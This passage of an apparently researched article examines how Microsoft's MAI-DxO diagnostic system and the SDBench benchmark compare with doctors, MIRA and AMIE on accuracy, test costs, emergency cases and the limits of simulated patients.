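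Discharge summaries also contain hindsight, because doctors write them at the end of the stay and may mention the diagnosis when describing the patient's first symptoms. Ferber and colleagues blanked out the diagnosis and told their simulated patient to ignore anything learned after arrival. They reviewed 933 conversations and found none in which the patient gave the diagnosis away, though in 31 the patient mentioned tests done before the visit. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) is stricter and excludes admissions whose history disclosed the diagnosis. The same problem applies to Microsoft's Gatekeeper. For the preprint, Microsoft checked 508 replies for leaks, but it had not yet added the emergency cases.

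### Why was the gap narrower?

MAI-DxO led the doctors by 33.5 percentage points on the emergency cases, compared with 47.1 points on the NEJM cases. The gap was smaller mainly because the doctors scored 10.7 points higher than the open-book doctors did on the NEJM cases. MAI-DxO scored 2.9 points lower than it did on the NEJM cases, which is within the margin of error of about 4 points for 325 cases.

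The doctors probably did better because they knew the diseases. A generalist who has treated pneumonia hundreds of times can think of it without a search engine. Neither IT之家 nor Сизов reports how many doctors worked on the emergency cases or whether they could use references. If they could not, it would be fairer to compare their score with the 22.3% that doctors without references scored on the NEJM cases, which would make the improvement 24.5 points.

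The doctors still missed more than half of these common cases, and MAI-DxO did no better on them than on the NEJM ones. These results are harder to explain, but part of the reason may be that some recorded diagnoses were impossible to reach from the available evidence. Ferber and colleagues had two physicians review 600 admissions that had already passed several automatic checks, and the physicians removed 26 (4.3%) because crucial information was missing.

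Cases like these lower everyone's score and also narrow the gap. If nobody can solve a share *u* of the cases, then:

observed gap = (1 − *u*) × gap on the solvable cases

If 10% of the cases were unsolvable, MAI-DxO would have solved 89% of the solvable ones and the doctors 52%, a gap of 37 points. Unsolvable cases could therefore explain some of the narrowing of the gap, but not the doctors' low score.

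The doctors in Microsoft's study may also have investigated less than they would at work. In the study by Ferber and colleagues, physicians who had completed their specialist training requested a physical examination for 87.8% of their simulated patients, although few doctors would admit a real patient without one. They also ordered only 28.3% of the blood measurements that the hospital had taken. The study's AI system requested an examination in 97.1% of cases and ordered 51.1% of the blood measurements. Clicking through a simulated record seems to make doctors less thorough, and having to type every request may have had the same effect on Microsoft's participants.

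### GPT-5 did about as well without the panel

According to Сизов, MAI-DxO made little difference to GPT-5's accuracy or test costs on the emergency cases. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without MAI-DxO, also at similar cost. Сизов gives no dollar figures for these cases.

The choice of base model therefore mattered more here than the orchestrator. GPT-5.5 with the short baseline prompt scored about 5 points higher than MAI-DxO on GPT-5, a difference of roughly 15 of the 325 patients, although some of that difference could be due to chance. On the NEJM cases, however, GPT-5.5 alone scored well below MAI-DxO on GPT-5.

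A hospital could probably get most of the benefit for its usual emergency patients from a good model and a page of instructions. The panel would help mainly with the occasional hard case. Suppose 1 admission in 20 is as difficult as an NEJM case, and the panel raises GPT-5.5's accuracy by 15 percentage points on those cases and not at all on the rest. Overall accuracy would rise by 0.05 × 15, or 0.75 percentage points, which is seven or eight more correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

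Those few patients might benefit a great deal, and the extra computing costs little, so the panel could still be worth running. But hospitals can't always tell on arrival which patients have an unusual disease. They could start with the base model alone and add the panel if the first tests leave the diagnosis unclear. That would save little money and miss patients whose rare disease looks like a common one, so running the panel for everyone may be simpler.

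### Is MIRA better than MAI-DxO?

Ferber and colleagues tested MIRA, the diagnostic agent from Kather's group, on 574 admissions and reported the results in *Nature* in June 2026. MIRA works inside a simulated hospital record system and starts with only the patient's main complaint. Its diagnosis matched the recorded one in 88.9% of cases.

Doctors worked on 311 of these cases, using the same simulated patient and the same tests. MIRA scored 87.8% on them. Four physicians with full specialist training scored 78.1%, and a separate group of six, four of whom were still in training, scored 71.1%. (冯维维's news report had attributed the 78.1% to the group of six.)

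The April 2026 study in *Science* also used emergency patients from Beth Israel. The OpenAI model it tested gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

| | MAI-DxO | MIRA | April 2026 *Science* study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-5 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | o1 |
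| Who chose the questions and tests | The AI | The AI | The patient's own doctors |
| AI score | 80.3% | 88.9% | 67% |
| Doctors' score | 46.8% | 78.1% and 71.1% | 55% |

MIRA has the highest score in the table, but it would be unlikely to beat a system built on GPT-5 if both had the same patients. MIRA is built mainly on GPT-4o, which did far worse than GPT-5 on the NEJM cases when each model worked alone. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* also pointed out that MIRA's base model was already outdated.

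MIRA's patients were probably easier to diagnose. Each had one of just eight conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel), pancreatitis, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, a blood clot in the lungs, or pancreatic cancer. Ferber and colleagues kept only patients whose emergency diagnosis matched their final one, which removed many of those whom doctors had initially misdiagnosed. They also dropped cases without the necessary scans. For pancreatic cancer, they gave MIRA and the doctors a summary of earlier tests, which sometimes included a biopsy that had already confirmed the cancer.

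MIRA's overall accuracy also depends on the mix of diseases. It diagnosed 146 of 148 appendicitis cases (98.6%) but only 72.4% of pneumonia cases and 77.6% of urinary tract infections. If the 88.9% figure covers all 574 cases, MIRA diagnosed about 85% of those that were not appendicitis.

The systems' leads over doctors can't be compared fairly either, because the doctors differed too. The doctors compared with MIRA worked in Germany, and the specialists among them had 7 to 15 years of clinical practice. Each of the four in the fully trained group also saw about 78 cases drawn from the same eight conditions, so they may have learned what to expect, whereas MIRA started every case afresh.

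Ranking the two systems would require running both on the same patients, with the same rules for missing results and the same grading. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* compares its own system, Decision2Care, with a newer version of MIRA in this way, but it does not include MAI-DxO. It runs the newer MIRA on three base models, tests each configuration five times per case, and scores every answer against the diagnosis recorded for the admission.

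### The limits of these cases

Emergency doctors also have to decide who can safely go home, and a set of only admitted patients cannot test this. Ferber and colleagues tried a modified version of MIRA on 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and lung clots, about half of which did not need admission. It admitted every patient who needed a bed. Among those who could have gone home, it also admitted 6 of the 20 with lung clots and 3 of the 22 with pneumonia. MAI-DxO could be equally cautious, and its 80.3% score would not show it. The score also doesn't cover healthy people who come in worried.

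All 325 patients went to one large teaching hospital, where Microsoft now plans to study MAI-DxO with real patients. A small rural hospital sees a different mix of diseases and may have fewer scanners. The records also end in 2019, so none of the patients had Covid-19.

Memorisation is less of a concern than with the NEJM cases, because researchers need permission to download the records. Ferber and colleagues consider it unlikely that language models were trained on them but can't rule it out. The database's maintainers could check by testing whether a model does worse on the 22,625 stays they withdrew in January 2023 to keep as a private test set. Those stays have been harder to obtain since then, although earlier versions of the database included them.

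The recorded diagnosis may be wrong. Ferber and colleagues had a physician check the diagnoses in 90 of their cases against the full record, and the physician agreed with all 90. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the Gatekeeper's leaks, the error rate in their set is below about 3%. But their cases had passed strict checks, and a set covering a broader range of diseases could include more doubtful diagnoses.

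A wrong diagnosis in the file does more harm on SDBench than in an ordinary test, because the Gatekeeper invents missing results to fit the recorded diagnosis. For example, the hospital might have recorded pneumonia for a patient who really had a clot in the lungs, and never ordered the scan that would have shown the clot. A participant who ordered that scan would receive an invented report showing no clot, and one who answered pneumonia would be marked correct. Microsoft could look for such cases by asking physicians to diagnose a sample of the 325 cases from the full hospital record, with the recorded diagnosis hidden.

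## Did it order cheaper tests than doctors?

The most accurate setting of MAI-DxO spent about $700 more per NEJM case than the doctors did. Two other settings spent less than half as much as the doctors and solved more than twice as many cases. These sums are estimates of what a US health system would charge for the visits and tests in a simulated case, so they depend on how Microsoft set the prices.

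### From a typed order to a price

Participants order tests in their own words, but American hospitals bill by code, so Microsoft uses a language model to translate each order into Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a standard set of codes for medical services. An order that combines a blood count with basic blood chemistry needs a code for each, and a biopsy guided by a scan may need several. The software then looks up each code in a health system's price list and adds the prices.

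For the preprint, Nori and colleagues took prices from a 2023 list that a large US health system had published under a federal price transparency rule. The software found codes for more than 98% of orders, and a language model estimated a price for the rest. The *Science* version reportedly uses a list from Kaiser Permanente Washington, consulted in April 2026.

Questions and physical examinations cost a flat $300 per visit. A visit covers any number of questions in a row and ends when the participant orders a test.

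In the *Science* study, MAI-DxO asked 25.5 questions before its first test and the doctors asked 5.6, but each paid the same $300, which favours a system that asks many questions. Questions can also replace expensive tests, as when MAI-DxO got the findings of a 63-year-old woman's earlier scans within the first $300 visit.

Charging by the question would reduce this advantage, but MAI-DxO's two cheaper settings would still cost less than the doctors. The doctors paid about $54 for each question they asked before their first test. At that rate, MAI-DxO's 25.5 questions would cost about $1,370 per case instead of $300. The most accurate setting would then cost nearly $1,800 more than the doctors.

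### What each participant spent

The table shows the accuracy and average test cost on the NEJM cases in the *Science* study. The cost for GPT-5 alone is an approximate figure from Сизов. The last column is the test cost divided by the accuracy.

| Participant | Accuracy | Test cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 83.2% | $5,431 | $6,530 |
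| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 80.9% | $2,241 | $2,770 |
| MAI-DxO, cheapest setting | 79.6% | $1,303 | $1,640 |
| Open-book physicians | 36.1% | $4,725 | $13,090 |
| GPT-5 with the baseline prompt | 78.9% | About $8,400 | About $10,650 |

The MAI-DxO setting that produced the headline score of 83.2% had diagnostic costs 15% higher than the doctors'. The cheapest setting's costs were 72% lower than the doctors', and it was only 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the most accurate setting.

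GPT-5 on its own is the most expensive participant. The panel cut its costs by about $3,000 per case, or 35%, while raising its accuracy by about 4 points. The preprint found a similar pattern with o3:

| Participant in the preprint | Accuracy | Test cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO on o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 |
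| o3 with the baseline prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| GPT-4o with the baseline prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| Closed-book physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |

When no budget was set, the panel's accuracy gain on o3 could have been due to chance, but its saving on tests was statistically significant. So for a strong base model, there is better evidence that the panel saves money than that it improves diagnoses.

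With only a short prompt, GPT-4o spent less on tests and diagnosed more accurately than the generalist doctors, who worked without reference materials. A model therefore doesn't need MAI-DxO's simulated panel of doctors to beat such generalists on cost and accuracy.

### The cost-accuracy frontier

A result is on the cost-accuracy frontier if no other result has both higher accuracy and lower test costs.

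In the *Science* table, all three MAI-DxO settings are on the frontier, because each gain in accuracy comes with a higher cost. GPT-5 on its own is off the frontier because the cheapest MAI-DxO setting is slightly more accurate and costs about $7,100 less. The doctors are also off it because the two cheaper MAI-DxO settings are more accurate and cost less, though the most accurate setting costs more than the doctors do.

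The frontier also allows a comparison between MAI-DxO and the doctors at equal cost. If a hospital ran the $5,431 setting on 78% of its cases and the $2,241 setting on the rest, it would spend an average of about $4,725 per case, the same as the doctors, and solve about 82.7% of the cases, compared with the doctors' 36.1%.

A frontier depends on which alternatives the researchers tried. Microsoft designed MAI-DxO to save money, but the baseline prompt did not ask GPT-5 to do so, and the preprint does not mention asking the doctors to keep costs down. GPT-5 might come close to the cheaper MAI-DxO settings with one extra sentence in its prompt about avoiding expensive tests, and doctors might have spent less with a budget, but the table includes neither comparison.

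### What the cost of a correct diagnosis hides

The cheapest MAI-DxO setting costs one-eighth as much per correct diagnosis as the doctors do. But careless guessing can also score well on this measure. A participant who asked a few questions, ordered no tests and named a disease would spend $300 per case. If that participant diagnosed 20% of patients correctly and 80% wrongly, each correct diagnosis would cost $1,500, less than for anyone in the *Science* table.

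The ratio is also an average, and the last few correct diagnoses cost far more than the earlier ones. Of the 304 cases, the cheapest setting solved 242, the next 246 and the most accurate 253. Moving from the cheapest setting to the next adds $938 per case and solves four more cases, or about $71,000 per extra diagnosis. Moving from there to the most accurate setting adds $3,190 per case and solves seven more, or about $139,000 per extra diagnosis.

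That might be worth paying if the extra patients had curable cancers, but much less so if they had conditions that doctors could only monitor. Gains of four and seven cases are also small enough to be partly luck, in which case the true price of an extra correct diagnosis is even higher.

Another cost missing from the ratio is what happens after a wrong answer. The benchmark stops counting once the participant gives a diagnosis, but a patient with the wrong one usually comes back for more tests, or has treatment that doesn't work. Doctors were wrong in 63.9% of cases and the most accurate setting in 16.8%. If *F* is the average further spending after a wrong diagnosis, the two cost the same when:

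$5,431 + 0.168 × *F* = $4,725 + 0.639 × *F*

This gives *F* = $1,500, which is not much for a patient as ill as those in the NEJM cases. If *F* is higher than that, the most accurate setting would be cheaper than the doctors overall, even though its tests cost more.

### The patient who drank hand sanitizer

In the preprint's clearest example of a saving, a patient had become intoxicated in hospital after swallowing hand sanitizer. The workup by o3 alone cost $3,431, including a brain MRI, and ended in the wrong diagnosis. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

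In the first round, Dr. Hypothesis had suggested a poison from inside the hospital because of the timing of the symptoms. After the patient admitted drinking sanitizer, a blood test for toxic alcohols showed raised acetone, which the body produces when it breaks down the isopropyl alcohol in some sanitizers. At least $300 of the $795 total was for the visit, so the tests cost no more than $495.

Nori and colleagues think o3 ordered tests that were reasonable for its candidate diagnoses, without comparing how much uncertainty each test would remove per dollar. In MAI-DxO, the Dr. Stewardship role made the panel consider whether a question to the patient could replace an expensive test.

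In the benchmark, an extra question during a visit costs nothing, which makes this strategy look especially good. The strategy also depends on a truthful answer. A real patient in treatment for alcohol withdrawal might deny drinking sanitizer, and the panel would then need more tests. But a doctor could still order the toxic alcohol test on suspicion alone, for far less than the tests o3 chose.

The researchers picked this case to explain a difference they had seen, so its 77% saving is not typical. With no budget limit, the panel's testing costs averaged 40% less than o3's.

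### How even was the cost comparison?

MAI-DxO usually ordered tests in batches, while the doctors in the preprint ordered them one at a time. When MAI-DxO was also limited to one test at a time on the 56 held-out cases, its cost fell by 21%, to $3,991.

The fairest cost comparison in the preprint is on the 56 cases that MAI-DxO and the doctors worked on in the same way. MAI-DxO spent $3,991, which was 35% more than the doctors' $2,963.

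The same adjustment could reverse the result in *Science*. If the doctors there also made one request at a time, and if limiting MAI-DxO in the same way cut the cost of its most accurate setting by 21%, that setting would cost about $4,260 per case, roughly $460 less than the doctors. This is a rough estimate, since the saving might be different with another base model. Still, the $700 gap is too small to settle whether MAI-DxO at its most accurate costs more or less than doctors. The evidence that its cheapest setting costs less is much stronger, since the doctors spent 3.6 times as much.

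The doctors' costs rose between the two versions, from $2,963 without references to $4,725 with them. Doctors who could look things up may have thought of more diseases to test for. But Microsoft also changed the price list, and different doctors may have taken part, so the increase does not show that references make doctors order more tests.

### Microsoft's claim of "half to a third"

According to 박, Microsoft said in October 2026 that MAI-DxO cuts the estimated cost of a diagnosis to a half or a third of that of existing systems by avoiding unnecessary tests. EconoTimes reports that a cost-optimised version reached 81% accuracy at less than half the cost of "comparison systems". Neither 박 nor EconoTimes says whether these systems include the doctors. The table below compares each setting with the doctors and with GPT-5 alone.

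| MAI-DxO setting | Share of the doctors' cost | Share of GPT-5's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, 83.2% | 115% | 65% |
| Cheaper, 80.9% | 47% | 27% |
| Cheapest, 79.6% | 28% | 16% |

"Half to a third" fairly describes the cost of the two cheaper settings compared with the doctors, and it understates their savings compared with GPT-5 alone. It does not describe the most accurate setting, which scored 83.2% and costs more than the doctors and about two thirds as much as GPT-5.

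Some reports did not separate the two. The subheading of International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) credits MAI-DxO with "higher accuracy and lower estimated testing costs" without specifying the setting. The *Science* abstract is more cautious. Microsoft's researchers write only of the "promise" of language models for "more accurate, lower-cost diagnoses" in the passage quoted by the Indian news site ummid.com in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026).

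Similar confusion followed the preprint. King and Nori announced a score of 85.5% and said that MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis more cost-effectively than physicians. The ensemble that scored 85.5% cost $7,184 per case, 2.4 times what the doctors spent. It was cheaper only per correct diagnosis, at about $8,400 against the doctors' $14,890. The same year, The Decoder reported in a headline that costs were cut by "nearly 70 percent". That is how much the budgeted version saved compared with o3 alone. Compared with the doctors, it saved 19%.

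Сизов mistakenly described the test cost as the estimated cost of running the AI. Nori and colleagues put the computing cost of o3 at about 15 cents per case, so the $8,400 for GPT-5 alone is tens of thousands of times too high to be a computing cost. A cheaper or faster model would reduce the $8,400 only if it also ordered fewer or cheaper tests.

### What a price leaves out

Nori and colleagues included cost in the benchmark to discourage participants from ordering every possible scan and biopsy. They argue that price is a useful stand-in for other burdens, because invasive or slow tests are often expensive.

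The cheaper test is sometimes the greater burden on the patient. A CT scan usually costs less than an MRI but exposes the patient to radiation. A needle biopsy beside the kidneys can cause bleeding, and it costs the same for a healthy 30-year-old as for a frail patient on blood thinners. A system that compares tests only by cost could choose a cheaper test that is riskier for the patient.

The benchmark also doesn't count waiting time, so ordering tests one at a time looks better there than it might in a hospital. A patient whose lungs are failing could be much better off with a slightly more expensive set of tests today than with a cheaper sequence spread over a week.

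The estimates also leave out the time doctors spend writing up results, the upkeep of machines and the patient's travel. They probably include too few repeat tests as well, because the Gatekeeper's invented results tend to be typical of the disease.

Prices vary between regions, hospitals and insurers, and the ranking of participants by cost can change when some prices differ more than others. Suppose one participant orders a $2,000 scan and another orders 20 blood tests at $60 each, for a total of $1,200. In a country where the scan costs $200 and each blood test $20, the first would spend $200 and the second $400. A change of this kind could easily reverse the small difference between the doctors and MAI-DxO's most accurate setting, but it would have to be much larger to make the cheapest setting cost more than the doctors.

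## What can a simulation not show?

Every patient in SDBench has a disease, usually a serious one. Nori and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that none of their cases involved a healthy person or someone with a harmless complaint. They therefore could not measure false positives, in which a system finds a disease that the patient does not have. The emergency department cases in the *Science* study do not fill this gap, because the hospital admitted all of those patients.

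### Healthy patients

False positives matter most when a disease is rare. Suppose a health service uses a diagnostic system to test 100,000 people for a disease that 1 in 1,000 of them has. The system finds 83% of those who have it, similar to MAI-DxO's score on the NEJM cases, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The 5% is an assumption, because Microsoft's study did not measure the false positive rate.

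Of the 100 people with the disease, the system flags 83. Of the 99,900 without it, the system flags 4,995. The share of flagged people who are ill is:

83 / (83 + 4,995) = 1.6%

Fewer than 2 in 100 of the flagged people have the disease, and the others face worry and further tests for nothing. Finding every ill person would hardly help, since the share would still be just under 2%. The false positive rate and the kind of people tested make much more difference:

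| How common the disease is | Healthy people wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 14% |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 65% |

The last row is closer to a hospital clinic, where another doctor has already picked out the patients with worrying symptoms.

"Nothing serious" is often the right answer in general practice but always wrong on SDBench. Doctors who have learned to expect minor illness may therefore lose marks for a habit that helps their own patients, while a system that always suspects a rare disease loses none. MAI-DxO's developers refined its instructions on NEJM cases, so it might search too hard for rare diseases in someone with a cold. It might instead be better than doctors at recognising healthy people. The study did not measure false positives for MAI-DxO or the doctors, so both remain possible.

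Healthy people sometimes get abnormal test results. Laboratories commonly set the normal range for a blood test so that 95% of healthy people fall inside it. If a healthy person has seven unrelated tests, about as many as the doctors ordered per case in the preprint, there is a 30% chance that at least one result is abnormal. A good diagnostician must know when to ignore such a result. SDBench gives little information about this skill, because the Gatekeeper generates missing results to fit the patient's disease.

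### Images and physical examination

Participants on SDBench never see an X-ray, a heart tracing, a tissue slide or the patient. They read text in which someone has already interpreted these things. In the case of the 63-year-old woman with Erdheim-Chester disease, the Gatekeeper reported "foamy histiocytes" in the biopsy. In a hospital, a pathologist would have had to recognise those cells under a microscope, and mistaking them for ordinary inflammation could have led the panel towards a wrong diagnosis.

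Text is a fairly realistic substitute for scans and biopsies, since most doctors rely on a specialist's written report. It is less realistic for signs that doctors notice themselves. *AgentClinic* gives infections and rashes as examples of conditions that a doctor often has to look at. At the bedside, a doctor can see that a patient is grey and sweating before asking anything, but on SDBench a participant has to think to ask. This may have held the doctors back more than it did MAI-DxO, which asks many more questions.

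The physical examination is also easier in the simulation. A participant who asks about swollen lymph nodes is told what a doctor found when feeling for them. MAI-DxO cannot press on an abdomen or listen to a heart, so in a clinic its accuracy would depend on the skill of whoever examined the patient.

Many language models can now read images directly, but the evidence on how well they read medical images is mixed. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 such models on questions with and without images, including chest X-rays, CT scans and heart tracings. Seven models were 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate on the questions with images, and the other 11 showed no significant difference. The questions with images may have been easier, so this result does not show that the seven models read the images well.

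### Answers from real patients

The Gatekeeper has the patient's complete file and gives clinical replies, and Nori and colleagues describe it as an "oracle" about the patient. Real patients forget a medicine, misunderstand a question, or leave out something embarrassing. The researchers note that Google also assessed the quality of conversations, including empathy, with its diagnostic system AMIE, but they chose to concentrate on accuracy and cost.

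An experiment with 1,298 UK adults suggests that this choice matters. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked each participant to imagine being in one or two written scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed and name the conditions behind their decision. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

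The models did very well when they received the full scenario directly. They did much worse when a person stood between them and the facts:

| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant, after using a model | Under 34.5% |

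People who used a model were less likely to name a relevant condition than people in the control group, and were no better at choosing the right level of care.

The table shows two separate problems. First, participants did not always give the model the facts it needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and that the missing symptoms came up later in only seven of those. One participant deliberately held something back to test the model. Second, many participants left the right condition out of their answer even when a model had suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at telling which ones to keep.

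Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

For MAI-DxO, the more relevant loss is the information that doesn't reach the model. If a doctor reads the system's diagnosis, the patient does not have to pick it out of a list, but the system still depends on what the patient tells it. The models in the experiment lost more than a quarter of their accuracy at this stage. The same proportional loss would reduce MAI-DxO's accuracy from 83.2% to about 60%.

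That figure is only a rough guide, and it may be too pessimistic. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models were much older than GPT-5. The participants also led the conversations, while MAI-DxO asks about 25 questions before ordering its first test and could draw out details that a patient would not volunteer. Doctors would lose some accuracy with real patients too, but they have years of practice at interviewing people, which they cannot use with an oracle that answers every question clearly.

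Bean and colleagues also tested whether simulated patients could stand in for real ones by repeating the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Across scenarios, their scores on this task showed no relationship to those of real participants, and their scores for choosing the level of care showed only a weak one. A simulation of this kind can therefore misrepresent which cases are hard as well as how hard they are. The Gatekeeper has a different role, reporting from a case file rather than playing a confused patient, but its answers are even further from how people talk about their symptoms.

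### What a correct diagnosis leaves out

A model can recognise a disease and still misjudge how quickly the patient needs help. In the same study, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, in only 56.3%. The second task had stricter marking, because only one of the five options was correct, while any relevant condition counted in the first.

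SDBench does not test urgency. The patient's condition stays the same however many rounds the participant takes, so a system that spends an hour asking questions gets the same score whether the patient has a slow-growing tumour or a torn aorta. According to Lapid, Microsoft plans to test triage next, in emergency department waiting rooms, where urgency is the main question.

The simulation also leaves out treatment, except that the Judge's scoring takes into account whether an imperfect diagnosis would change it. The Judge's five-point scale separates a partly correct answer from one that "would likely lead to harmful care", but the accuracy figures count both as wrong. MAI-DxO got about 51 of the 304 NEJM cases wrong, and its accuracy would be the same whether those errors were all harmless or all dangerous.

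Tests carry no risk in the simulation, where no patient bleeds or gets an infection after a biopsy. Nori and colleagues say that a practical system would have to account for the individual patient's risks, how invasive and uncomfortable each test is, how long the results take when someone is acutely ill, and whether the local hospital offers the test. It would also have to deal with insurers' approval.

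In SDBench, participants can only ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis. A family doctor can also refer the patient to a specialist, try a treatment and see whether it works, or ask the patient to come back in a week. SDBench gives no credit for these decisions or for admitting uncertainty, so the best strategy for a participant with no good idea is always to guess.

This could lead a hospital to choose the wrong system. For example, one system might diagnose all 100 of its patients, getting 83 right and 17 wrong. Another might diagnose 75 of the same 100, getting 72 right and 3 wrong, and refer the other 25 to specialists. On SDBench the first would score 83% and the second 72%. Many hospitals would prefer the second, especially if wrong diagnoses led to dangerous treatment. MAI-DxO's final "are you sure?" check does not solve this problem, because it gives the model no option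 to refer the patient.

Nori and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish the clinical efficacy" of MAI-DxO in real-world decisions, and that future work should test it in everyday clinical settings.

### Are language models bad at differential diagnosis?

Rao and colleagues found that language models are weaker at the differential than at the final diagnosis. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The cases unfold in stages, with questions about the differential, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. On the differential questions, many of the models gave an incomplete or incorrect answer more than 80% of the time. The researchers conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open.

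The 80% failure rate makes the models' weakness on differential questions look much larger than it is, because an answer counted as fully correct only if it included every right disease and no wrong one. Suppose a question lists six diseases and a model judges each correctly 75% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get all six right only 18% of the time and fail the other 82%. Full marks are easier to get on a final diagnosis, which usually has one right answer. The weakness is still real, since accuracy in the researchers' regression analysis was about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final diagnoses.

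Rao and colleagues also switched off the models' optional reasoning settings and did not test systems that add steps or tools to a model. MAI-DxO adds steps that might help, because Dr. Hypothesis writes out a differential and Dr. Challenger raises objections. The study therefore provides little evidence about how good MAI-DxO's differentials are. Rao and colleagues also did not compare the models with doctors.

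SDBench provides some indirect evidence on the same question. On SDBench, a model that never considers the right disease will often fail to request the finding that reveals it, whereas the text of the MSD cases supplies the findings regardless. GPT-5 still solved 78.9% of the NEJM cases without the panel, so any weakness in its early lists did not usually stop it from reaching the answer.

The early list can matter even when the final answer is right, because a doctor may need to rule out a dangerous disease before investigating a more likely one. A list of three may be too short to include the dangerous disease, and the Judge does not grade these lists. Physicians could grade the lists in MAI-DxO's transcripts on whether they leave out dangerous diseases.

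*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that reviewers were more impressed by a model that advised clinicians in African primary care. They judged its differential reasoning strong in 83% of responses and incomplete in 15%. In one way the task was easier, because the model was given the clinician's diagnosis and could get full credit for correctly agreeing with it. The reviewers found major gaps or misleading information in 1.6% of responses. One response did not mention a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. A pregnancy outside the womb can cause that pain and can be fatal, so a doctor needs to rule it out even if appendicitis seems more likely.

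## What has happened when diagnostic AI met real patients?

Microsoft has not yet reported any results for MAI-DxO with real patients. The closest evidence comes from AMIE, a Google system that interviewed patients at a Boston clinic before they saw a doctor. Supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses usually included the right one. The clinic's doctors wrote more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE did. It takes a randomised trial to find out whether patients do better when their doctors use such a system.

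### Microsoft's planned study

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital whose records supplied its emergency department cases. Patients will receive their normal care, and those who consent will also talk to the AI, Begeek reports. Researchers will then compare its recommendations with the doctors'. The study is prospective, meaning researchers enrol patients first and then record what happens to them. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft has given no start date. Neither outlet gives the number of patients, the departments involved or the outcomes to be measured. They also don't mention a public registration, which would commit the researchers to those outcomes in advance.

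This parallel design protects patients because their treatment does not depend on the AI. Researchers can measure how often MAI-DxO and the doctors agree, and reviewers can search the transcripts for unsafe advice, such as telling someone with a torn aorta to wait a week. To find missed diagnoses, the researchers would also have to establish what each patient really had, for example by checking the hospital's records some weeks later, because the AI and the doctor may agree and both be wrong.

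Suppose they do this for 1,000 patients, the AI and the doctors are each right about 80% of them, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 640 patients | 160 patients |
| AI wrong | 160 patients | 40 patients |

The AI could help the 160 patients whom only it diagnosed correctly. (The real number would probably be smaller, because a patient who puzzles a doctor is more likely to puzzle the AI too.) It could also harm the 160 whom only the doctor diagnosed correctly, if the doctor gave way to it. Let *a* be the share of the first group in which a doctor who saw the AI's diagnosis would adopt it, and *b* the same share of the second group:

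extra correct diagnoses = 160 × *a* − 160 × *b*

If *a* is 50% and *b* is 20%, the AI adds 48 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. If doctors cannot tell good advice from bad and adopt both equally often, the AI adds none. A parallel study can provide the numbers for the table, but it cannot measure *a* or *b* if the doctors make their diagnoses without seeing the AI's advice.

Tests are also a difficulty because a hospital, unlike the Gatekeeper, has results only for the tests its doctors chose to do. If MAI-DxO recommends a biopsy and nobody performs it, the system has to continue without the result. The study should therefore be a better test of MAI-DxO's questions and early differentials than of the whole sequence. The missing results also make savings hard to confirm. Researchers could price the tests MAI-DxO recommends, but they would not know whether those tests would have found the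 disease.

Talking to MAI-DxO could affect a patient's care even if the doctor never reads the conversation. A patient who has just answered 25 questions may describe the illness more clearly, which would help the doctor do better than usual. Microsoft could measure this effect by having a randomly chosen half of the patients talk to MAI-DxO after seeing the doctor.

### How Google tested AMIE in a clinic

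AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models without extra medical training. Between April and November 2025 it interviewed people who had booked urgent appointments at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care practice. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, and a preprint by Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, describes it in detail.

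Each patient had a text chat with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. AMIE asked about the complaint, summarised the information it had gathered so that the patient could correct it, and named some possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor was due to receive the transcript and a summary before the visit.

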